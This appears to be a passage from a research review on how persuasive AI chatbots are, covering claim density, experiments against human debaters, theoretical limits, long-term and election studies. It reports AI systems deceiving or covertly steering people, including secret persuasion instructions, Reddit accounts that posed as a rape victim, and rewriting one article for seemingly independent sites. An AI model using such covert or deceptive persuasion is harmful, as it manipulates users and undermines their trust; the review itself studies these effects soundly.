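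Throughput is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in one conversation. "Traffic fell by a fifth in the first year" counts whether or not it is true, while "families deserve clean air" does not.

### Claim counts in the *levers* study

Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims in 91,000 persuasive conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims also moved opinion further, by 0.30 percentage points for each extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

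They compared prompts rather than individual conversations because they had assigned the prompts at random. In individual conversations, interested people might have drawn more claims out of the model and also been easier to persuade. But the number of claims was not itself assigned at random. A prompt that asks for facts also changes a model's tone and choice of arguments, so the 0.30 pp may include the effects of those changes.

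Across all combinations of model, post-training, prompt and personalization, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models that their developers had post-trained, it explained 75%.

The number of claims explains little of the gain from using a reward model to select replies. In the open models, selection increased persuasion by 2.3 pp and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those extra claims account for about 0.35 pp. The other 2 pp must have come from something else, perhaps better claims.

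### An AI held to human speed

In the contest with expert debaters, the AI's replies were more than five times as long as theirs and appeared almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a restricted AI to their second experiment. The software delayed each reply by about a minute and a half, and the prompt set a target length. Because models didn't follow the target closely, the researchers reset it every day to bring the overall average to 51 words. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its new target would have been 41.

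| Persuader | Words per message | Time per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 6.5 | about 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | about 5 | −4.1 pp |

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), leaving it about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an interval of about 1.7 pp either way on the difference. Participants were assigned to the restricted AI at random, so we can be confident that the restriction caused the drop. We can be less confident that the missing claims caused it, because shorter messages also have less room for explanations, analogies and answers to objections, and people had to wait for every reply. Testing one AI that writes long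 messages slowly and another that writes short ones instantly would help to separate these effects.

The other evidence from the contest is correlational. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the groups differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned persuaders a number of claims to make. Two findings favour the number of claims over length alone as an explanation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and the pattern also held among the human persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small and not statistically significant.

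It is harder to explain the restricted AI's tie with the debaters by the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either a claim persuades more when a debater makes it, or the restriction made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to claims, such as the long waits.

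### What an extra claim is worth

As an illustration, suppose that the lost claims explain the whole 4.2 pp, and that every doubling of claims adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so:

*gain from doubling the claims = 4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 pp*

Going from 12 to 24 claims would then add 2.6 pp, or about 0.22 pp per claim. Going from 37 to 74 would add the same 2.6 pp, but at only 0.07 pp per claim, and the AI would have to write about 1,900 more words at its usual rate. On this curve, adding claims has diminishing returns, as increasing model size does. The *levers* study is consistent with this. If every claim added 0.30 pp, losing 25 of them would have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 pp, not 4.2. Conversations in the *levers* study contained only 5.6 claims on average, and an extra claim may add more when there are few.

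The estimate of 2.6 pp per doubling may be too high. Before coaching, the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation and trailed the AI by 6.0 pp. The AI made 37 claims, and going from 3 to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, so the gap works out to about 1.7 pp per doubling.

### Experiments that changed the facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly by taking them away. In the study, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it. The standard version of the chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by only 3.8 points. This version made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

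Chen and colleagues object to this kind of test because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at the task in general. The objection is reasonable, and Costello and colleagues accept that their prompt removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail. The experiment shows that some evidence is necessary for a large effect, but not that more evidence is always better.

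Results from Costello and colleagues give some reason to doubt that making more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive. One version of their chatbot was told to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It wrote about half as many words as the full-length version and made 18 claims instead of 26, yet it reduced belief by 13.8 points. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points, making fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 1.5 points. A loss that large is only just within the interval for the difference between the versions, which runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

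Results from the newer commercial models raise a similar doubt. The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, even though it made the model rely more on sources and numbers. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent this evidence was in each conversation but did not count claims, so GPT-5 may not have made more of them. But because they assigned the prompt at random, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts always help.

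### How more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion.

Each claim may move the person a little, and these effects may add up. Returns would then diminish only if later claims were weaker or people paid them less attention. The idea that claims add up fits the finding that the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 percentage points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). People who knew less had more to learn, though they may also have held their opinions less firmly.

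Another possible explanation is that most claims have no effect on a given person, and making more of them raises the chance of including one that does. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing someone's mind. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* claims, or 46% for 12 claims, 85% for 37 and 98% for 74, so returns diminish as claims are added. This would also explain how a brief chatbot could persuade as well as a long-winded one, if it kept its best claims. But if success depended on finding the right claim, personalization should have helped more than it did in the *levers* study, unless the models used the information badly.

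People may instead take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. The ten-month follow-up is some evidence against this, because the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. In the conspiracy experiment, people whose belief fell mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own reasons, but this is weak evidence because people often don't know what persuaded them. A better test would give everyone the same few strong claims and add different numbers of weak ones. If adding weak claims increased persuasion, the number of claims would explain part of the effect.

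### Confidence, warmth and longer conversations

AI systems might also persuade better because they sound more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz. People chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and these words predicted successful persuasion.

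Even in that study, confident wording could explain only about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead when five features of the text were analyzed together. Length explained 4.8 points, although that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The evidence is clearer in the contest with expert humans, where the AI used fewer confident words than the humans did and adjusting for confident wording did not reduce its lead.

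Warmth is harder to separate from the amount of text, because AI systems often provide more of both. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that people in an experiment found conversations with GPT-4 more pleasant than those with human persuaders. But GPT-4 also wrote four times as many sentences and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Any of these could have made it more persuasive.

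Costello and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of warmth. They told one version of their chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them. It did much less to build rapport but used about as much evidence, and it reduced belief by 11.6 points, slightly more than the standard version. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from rapport, but a large one is unlikely. Human persuaders in the contest who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

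People's ratings of their partners in the contest support the same conclusion. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7. These ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment, since people who were not persuaded may have rated the arguments lower for that reason.

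Longer conversations do not explain the AI's lead. The restricted AI kept people talking for almost exactly as many turns as the unrestricted one and still lost 4.2 pp. A persuader also does not need many turns to have a large effect. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single message from GPT-5.2, written to answer the person's reasons, had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (58 to 101%).

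### Do people argue less with a machine?

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino argues that this is because people think an AI's position is fixed and see little point in trying to change it.

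Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people in the contest whether their partner was human or ask them to guess. Tomaino's effect could still have occurred, because it depends on what people believe. Few humans could write a 300-word reply in under a second, so many people probably realised they were talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. Even without a label, 98 to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Adding a label made no difference to how far they were persuaded, but this is not evidence against Tomaino, because almost everyone already knew.

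If people in the contest also guessed correctly who they were talking to, they may have argued less with the AI than with the debaters, which would explain some of its lead. The restriction could have reduced this advantage too, because people rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like and so may have argued back more. Part of the 4.2 pp could then be due to who people thought they were talking to rather than the loss of claims.

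Two findings suggest that this part is small. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment by Boissin and others in which a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert. In the *levers* study, every persuader was an AI, yet persuasion still rose with the number of claims. Tomaino's effect may be stronger on questions of taste, where neither side has many facts to offer.

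However, people do seem to resist persuasion more when they argue back. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion, people reported more counterarguing and the average shift in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3. The researchers measured counterarguing only after people gave their final opinions, so they cannot show that it caused the smaller shift. An experiment could test how much Tomaino's effect contributes to the AI's lead by sending everyone the same long replies after a human-length delay and varying only whether people believe a person or a machine is writing them.

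## Is there a limit set by the person being persuaded?

People's time, reading speed and distrust must limit persuasion at some point, but current AI systems do not seem to have reached that limit, even in short conversations. The four main arguments for such a limit concern the rating scale, how fast people read, how a rational person weighs evidence, and how readily people distrust a stranger with an agenda.

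### Room on the scale

Ratings cannot go above 100, so if everyone in an experiment started at 50, even a perfect persuader could not raise the average rating by more than 50 percentage points.

The rating scale's upper limit affects results before anyone reaches 100. Suppose a persuader closes a quarter of the distance between each person's rating and 100. Someone who starts at 20 moves 20 points, while people who start at 60 and 90 move 10 and 2.5. Something like this may have happened in the contest with expert humans. The AI led by 8.7 pp among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, but by only 3.7 pp at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues say the smaller lead may partly reflect having less room for change. If the two groups had started at 30 and 70, for instance, they would have had 70 and 30 points of room, and a lead proportional to that room would be 2.3 times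 as large in the first group. The actual ratio was 2.4.

The limit at 100 comes from the questionnaire more than from the person, since someone who reaches it can still become harder to win back or start giving money to the cause. It is also a long way off. The average start is 50, so the AI's 13 pp would use up about a quarter of the available room. The scale matters mainly because it can create a false appearance of a limit on persuasion. When most people already support a position, brilliant and mediocre persuaders will get similar results, so researchers comparing them need positions on which opinion is divided.

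### How much a person can read

The AI's lead over humans seems to depend heavily on how much it writes, and people can only read so fast. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. Nobody can read 1,000 words per minute without losing much of the meaning, despite what speed-reading courses promise.

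In the contest, a typical conversation had six AI replies of 294 words and lasted 14 minutes. We can compare what the AI wrote with what an average reader could have read in that time:

*words written = 6 × 294 = 1,764*

*words readable = 14 × 238 = 3,332*

Reading the AI's replies therefore took about seven and a half minutes, or about 53% of the available time, which left six and a half minutes for thinking and typing. The person could have read at most 1.9 times as much, and only if they had stopped answering. The replies took up 72% of the time for a slow reader (175 words per minute) and 42% for a fast one (300 words per minute).

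Based on the earlier estimates of the effect of doubling the number of claims, filling all the remaining time would add only about 2 pp. Writing faster would add nothing, since the replies already appeared in under a second. If some people skimmed, the limit on how many claims are useful is even closer. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a rapid stream of claims might leave people unable to tell what matters most.

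A persuader that can't use more words can still choose more persuasive ones, as the brief chatbot in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment seems to have done. Longer sessions also raise the reading limit, and the average adult can read about 14,000 words in an hour.

### What a perfectly rational audience would allow

Economists have derived a limit on persuasion that would hold no matter how clever the persuader was or how much time it had. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far one person can influence another who knows the persuader's motives and updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

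Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must report the full result.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when the result points to guilt, she puts the chance of guilt at exactly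 50% and convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

No other investigation could produce more convictions. Under Bayes's rule, the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it, which was 0.3. Suppose she convicts a share *q* of defendants. Her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 in each of those cases, so her average belief across all cases is at least 0.5 × *q*. Therefore:

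*0.5 × q ≤ 0.3, so q ≤ 0.6*

More generally, when the starting belief is below the threshold, the highest possible share of convictions is the starting belief divided by the threshold. A judge who started at 0.45 could convict up to 90% of defendants, and one who started at 0.1 could convict up to 20%. Running more investigations doesn't raise this limit, because ten investigations together amount to one large investigation.

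The model also implies that persuasion doesn't change the judge's average belief. Convictions rise from 0 to 60 in 100 cases, but her belief that the defendant is guilty falls to zero in 40 cases and rises to 50% in the other 60, so the average is still 30%. In AI experiments, by contrast, average opinion moves a long way towards whatever the AI argues for.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Supporters moved against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations, and opponents moved in favour of it by 0.22. If people had expected a one-sided case and discounted it correctly, some would have found it weaker than expected and moved the other way, and the average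 shift would have been about zero. The result suggests that people did not discount the case correctly, but this is uncertain because a rating of agreement is not a probability. Both camps may also have been overconfident to begin with, in which case good evidence should have moved each towards the other.

The 60% limit rests on several assumptions:

- The prosecutor and the judge start with the same belief about the defendant.
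- The prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result.
- The judge knows how he designed the investigation.
- She applies Bayes's rule without error.
- He cannot change what she wants, so the threshold stays at 50%.

When these assumptions fail, the limit can move either way. Suppose the prosecutor can fabricate evidence. If the judge believes that all evidence is honest and conclusive, she will convict everyone. If she assumes that he would call any defendant guilty, she will ignore him and convict no one. A persuader might also change how confident someone needs to be before acting. Someone who thinks a policy has a 30% chance of working may oppose it at first, then support it after hearing that a pilot would be cheap and easy to reverse, even though they still put its chance of working at 30%.

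Conversations with chatbots seem closer to the case of the trusting judge. An AI can choose the claims that help its side without the other person seeing what it left out. People in the contest were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how persuasive AI can become. But Kamenica and Gentzkow do show that persuasion can have a limit that doesn't depend on the persuader's skill, provided the audience knows how the persuader selected the evidence. Disclosure rules help with this in court, but a person chatting with a persuasive AI usually has nothing similar.

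### Are people too distrustful to be moved far?

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020) argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. He thinks human communication could become as rich as it is only because people check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the argument, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When these checks give no clear answer, they keep their existing view. Mercier calls this "open vigilance" because checking allows people to be open to useful information.

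In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host suggested that, on this view, AI would end up not much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. Mercier agreed, although he said he knew little about language models. His main reason was the difficulty of getting people's attention. An AI might write a more persuasive book than any human author, but few people would read it, and those few would probably have strong views already.

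He also agreed that people who can no longer tell honest material from tricks would stop changing their minds. If so, better persuaders could make audiences more stubborn, and the limit would fall over time. Some evidence suggests that suspicion has this effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions changed their views only about half as much.

The best reply to Mercier starts from his own concession in the interview that personal conversation changes minds. He mentioned an experiment in which canvassers' 20-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights had a small but detectable effect. He also thought that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. He doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, since there is only one Peter Singer. A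 chatbot removes that constraint, but people still have to be willing to spend the time. His remaining argument is therefore mostly about how many people can be reached, and less about how far they move once they are listening.

The large effects of AI conversations are consistent with Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments, but they count against one of his stronger claims. He writes in the book that changing minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". The AI in the contest was an anonymous stranger with no record of reliability, yet it moved people by 13 pp in a quarter of an hour. Changing someone's religion or getting hold of their savings may require long-established trust, but changing their opinion on a policy evidently does not.

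*Book Review*, a critical review of Mercier's book on the anthropology website Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are not generally gullible but argues that vigilance still leaves plenty of room for deception. People readily accept claims that fit what they already think, and they give more credit to anyone who seems to have knowledge or status. The reviewer's best example comes from the book. With only a business card and a good manner, a respectable-looking stranger convinced Mercier that he was a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet, and left with 20 euros. A language model can easily exploit this weakness because it can sound knowledgeable about almost any subject.

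### Have current systems reached a limit?

Any limit on how much a short conversation can persuade someone must be higher than what the best human groups in the contest achieved. The AI was well ahead of even the coached debaters, the best human group at 9.7 percentage points. If the limit were close to what skilled humans achieve, the better persuaders would all have scored just below it.

Post-training has also continued to increase persuasion, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows most clearly. The results for reply selection are harder to interpret. In the *levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it changed commercial models' persuasive effect by only −0.08 pp in one experiment and +0.80 pp in the next. These small changes could mean that the models were near a ceiling, or that the candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter. The second explanation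 fits better, because the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive reached 15.9 pp, well above the commercial models' average without selection.

Research ethics may also hold down the measured effects. Linch describes a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers had GPT-4o argue with people on a Reddit debating forum, where it seems to have ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, where paid raters scored arguments in the style of that forum, the same model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is hard to interpret. But the Reddit accounts also lied about who was writing, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. An ethics board would rarely approve this, so ordinary experiments leave out methods that a dishonest persuader would use.

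### Months of contact

Even if there were a firm limit on how much one short conversation could change someone's mind, a persuader with months might get past it. At 14 minutes a day, the average person could read about 600,000 words in six months, the length of several long books. The persuader could return to an objection after thinking of a better answer, or wait until something in the news made the person more receptive.

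Forgetting works in the other direction, since most of the effect of a conversation fades within months. Suppose an AI talks to someone once a month, each conversation adds 13 pp, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, roughly the share that survived a month in the *levers* study. The effect just after each conversation would be 13 pp, then 18.2, then 20.3, approaching:

*13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 21.7 pp*

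The effect would be about 8.7 pp just before each conversation. Repeated conversations would keep opinion well above where a single one leaves it, but the effect would level off even though no single conversation had a ceiling. The real figure would probably be lower, because the AI would run out of new arguments. It could be higher if reminders made the effect fade more slowly.

The largest experiment on long-term contact found very little persuasion. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other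 two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 pp | 21 pp |

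Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden persuasion built up, but participants received so little of it that this is weak evidence that people resist slow influence. The chatbot could bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session, and only in passing. Over eight weeks, it did so in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for the policy and 1.8 when arguing against. Two people in five never saw it mentioned. If every mention had the same small effect, it would take roughly 25 mentions to match the effect of the open conversation, though that number is very uncertain.

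Another part of the experiment suggests that the chatbot had too few opportunities to persuade people, not that they resisted it. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the same service. The chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them and to give the rest a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot could therefore persuade people when they were discussing the subject with it.

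We can therefore learn a lot from the experiment about hidden persuasion in small doses, but little about what months of open argument would do. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that format. In it, 770 Italian adults discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks, ten turns at a time. After each session they reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion. But the study had no control group without these conversations, and the models were instructed to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, not to argue for a side. The data also include only those who finished all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered, and people who found the conversations annoying had a reason to leave. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had an AI argue openly for one position with the same people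 over several months and compared them with a control group.

Language models may also use persuasion regularly in everyday conversations without anyone intending it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on subjects such as mental health and politics. Of the 7,657 model replies they examined, all but three used at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of human comments on the same questions. But they defined persuasion broadly, and the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which is hard to avoid in a helpful answer. The users were also simulated, so the study can't show whether any of these replies changed a real person's mind.

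### Trust and voice

Every persuader in the contest was a stranger. If Mercier is right that trust makes people easier to influence, an assistant someone has relied on for a year could have more influence than any of them. Trust in the service that Velez and colleagues built rose during the first four weeks, but only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They did not test whether that trust made open persuasion more effective, because a separate chatbot inside the survey did the open persuading.

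A trusted assistant that people use for a long time may also have to be more careful than a persuader that expects to meet each person only once. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users who notice something like that may stop trusting the product or stop using it.

An AI could probably say less by voice than in text. In *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, people read silently at 252 words per minute but talked about familiar topics at 175. An AI that spoke at that pace would deliver about 30% fewer words than people could read in the same time. It could speak faster, since a review cited by Brysbaert found that comprehension falls only slowly up to about 275 words per minute. People can also listen while driving or cooking, so they might give a spoken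 conversation more time. It is unknown whether a warm voice would make up for fewer facts.

### Control over what a person sees

A persuader that also chooses what someone reads can get around limits that would hold in an honest conversation. Take a person who, like the judge, starts out 30% confident in a claim and changes their mind at 50%. They read an article that they consider twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%, so they don't change their mind. Suppose instead that the persuader has the same article rewritten for three websites that look independent, and the person reads all three. Their odds double three times, to 24:7, or 77%. They have applied Bayes's rule correctly to each article, but they wrongly believe the articles are independent evidence.

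An AI company has milder ways to steer what its users see. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had come across the subject of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. Three weeks later, the share had risen to 60%. They estimate that reaching that level at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. People could still talk about whatever they liked, and the other 40% either gave the chatbot no opening to raise basic income or gave it one that it didn't use.

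## Do the effects found in experiments carry over to elections and everyday life?

The effects probably carry over to people who are willing to discuss politics with an AI, but very few voters have accepted a campaign's invitation to do so. Most of the evidence that AI persuasion is missing from real elections is about how many people it reaches, and we can learn little from it about the effect on those who do talk to an AI.

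### Conversations before real elections

The best evidence that AI can shift opinion during a live campaign comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments took place before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. People rated the candidates, then had a short text conversation, typically three to five rounds, with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The researchers chose the candidate at random, so many people faced a model arguing for someone they opposed.

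In the United States (about 2,300 people), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters roughly half as far towards Trump. In Canada (about 1,500 people) and Poland (about 2,100), the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, also found a large effect.

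The American result of 4 points is small compared with the 13 pp in the contest with expert humans, but opinions of Trump and Harris were unusually hard to move. The advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016 moved a presidential candidate's rating by only a little over 1 pp. That average covers all viewers, while the 4 points covers only people who opposed the candidate, so the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage over the advertisements.

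Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If the American effect faded at that rate, a conversation in September would have had an effect of a little over 1 point on election day. Lin and colleagues measured preferences and voting intentions, not votes. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that a hidden persuader might do better. But the participants had also agreed to the conversation, which probably matters more.

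### From opinions to actions

An election depends on what people do, and the conversations that change opinions most may not have the largest effect on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults. Models tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition, for example to replace the voting system or to protect trees. A signature counted only if the person opened the petition page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

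In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points over a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. People also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The second experiment, in March 2026, used partly different models, prompts and petitions, and the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points.

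The information prompt, which was the best at changing opinions in the *levers* study, was no better than other prompts at getting people to sign a petition. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of 200 other persuasion prompts, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the mixture. In the second experiment, it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by one that helped people plan when and how they would act.

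Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conditions with larger effects on support had larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (95% interval roughly −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across the eight strategies (roughly −0.6 to 0.8). These correlations are weak evidence because there are so few conditions and because random error in each condition's estimate pulls any correlation towards zero. The direct comparison of prompts is better evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random and found the same pattern twice.

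The difference probably arose partly because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to act than to convert opponents. The experiments did not test this on voting, which takes more effort than filling in a form already on the screen.

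This weakens some of the comparisons in earlier sections, because most of what we know about model size, post-training, prompts and personalization comes from ratings of agreement, and these factors could rank differently for actions. The AI's advantage over human persuaders is better supported, since it also raised more money than professional canvassers did.

### How attention limits total influence

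A campaign has to find willing listeners before it can persuade them, so its total influence is a product of three numbers:

*total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation*

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions, and the model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied.

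Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and each reply leads to a conversation as persuasive as those in the contest with expert humans:

*1,000,000 × 0.017 × 13 pp = 221,000 points in total*

That is an average shift of 0.22 pp across all million voters. Even this is optimistic, because the 13 pp came from conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and many people who answer a campaign text send one line or ask not to be contacted again. If only 15% of those who reply have a real conversation, the average shift falls to about 0.03 pp.

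Other response rates are of the same order. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting candidate Chris Taylor sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at Vector Political, which sells the technology, gives a higher response rate of 5 to 10%, with 10 to 20% of those people going on to exchange ten or more texts. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. These figures are consistent if a "conversation" means an exchange of ten or more texts, which would make the rate of real engagement about 1%.

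Ordinary campaign texts, which need no reply, have effects of a similar size. Northeastern Global News reports a study in which text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points. Turnout and opinion ratings are different outcomes, but the comparison suggests that using an AI that can reply doesn't necessarily make text messages, which most people ignore, much more effective.

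The formula also shows why further gains in persuasive skill may matter less than they seem to. In the *levers* study, ten times the computation added about 1.8 pp to the effect of a conversation. Adding that to 13 pp would raise total influence by 14%. A campaign could get the same increase by raising its response rate from 1.7% to just over 1.9%, perhaps with a better opening text. The response rate also has far more room to grow, since it could in principle rise tenfold, while a tenfold rise in the 13 pp effect would exceed the 100-point scale.

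### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get people's attention by trying to recruit them for conversations with a political chatbot. They first spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations. They then offered $1 to anyone who would chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. A third option was to hire people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

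To turn these costs into a price per persuaded voter, the researchers assumed that each conversation would add 5 pp to support for a policy, roughly the effect they had measured after five weeks. Twenty conversations then win one supporter:

| Method | Cost of one conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
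| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Their estimate for conventional video advertising was $100, so chatbots appear to be the better buy. That result depends almost entirely on how much of each effect they assumed would survive outside the experiment. People in an experiment watch an advertisement because the researchers tell them to, so its effect in real life is presumably smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers assumed 1% for advertisements and 100% for chatbots. They chose the lowest answer for advertisements because field experiments usually find very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident.

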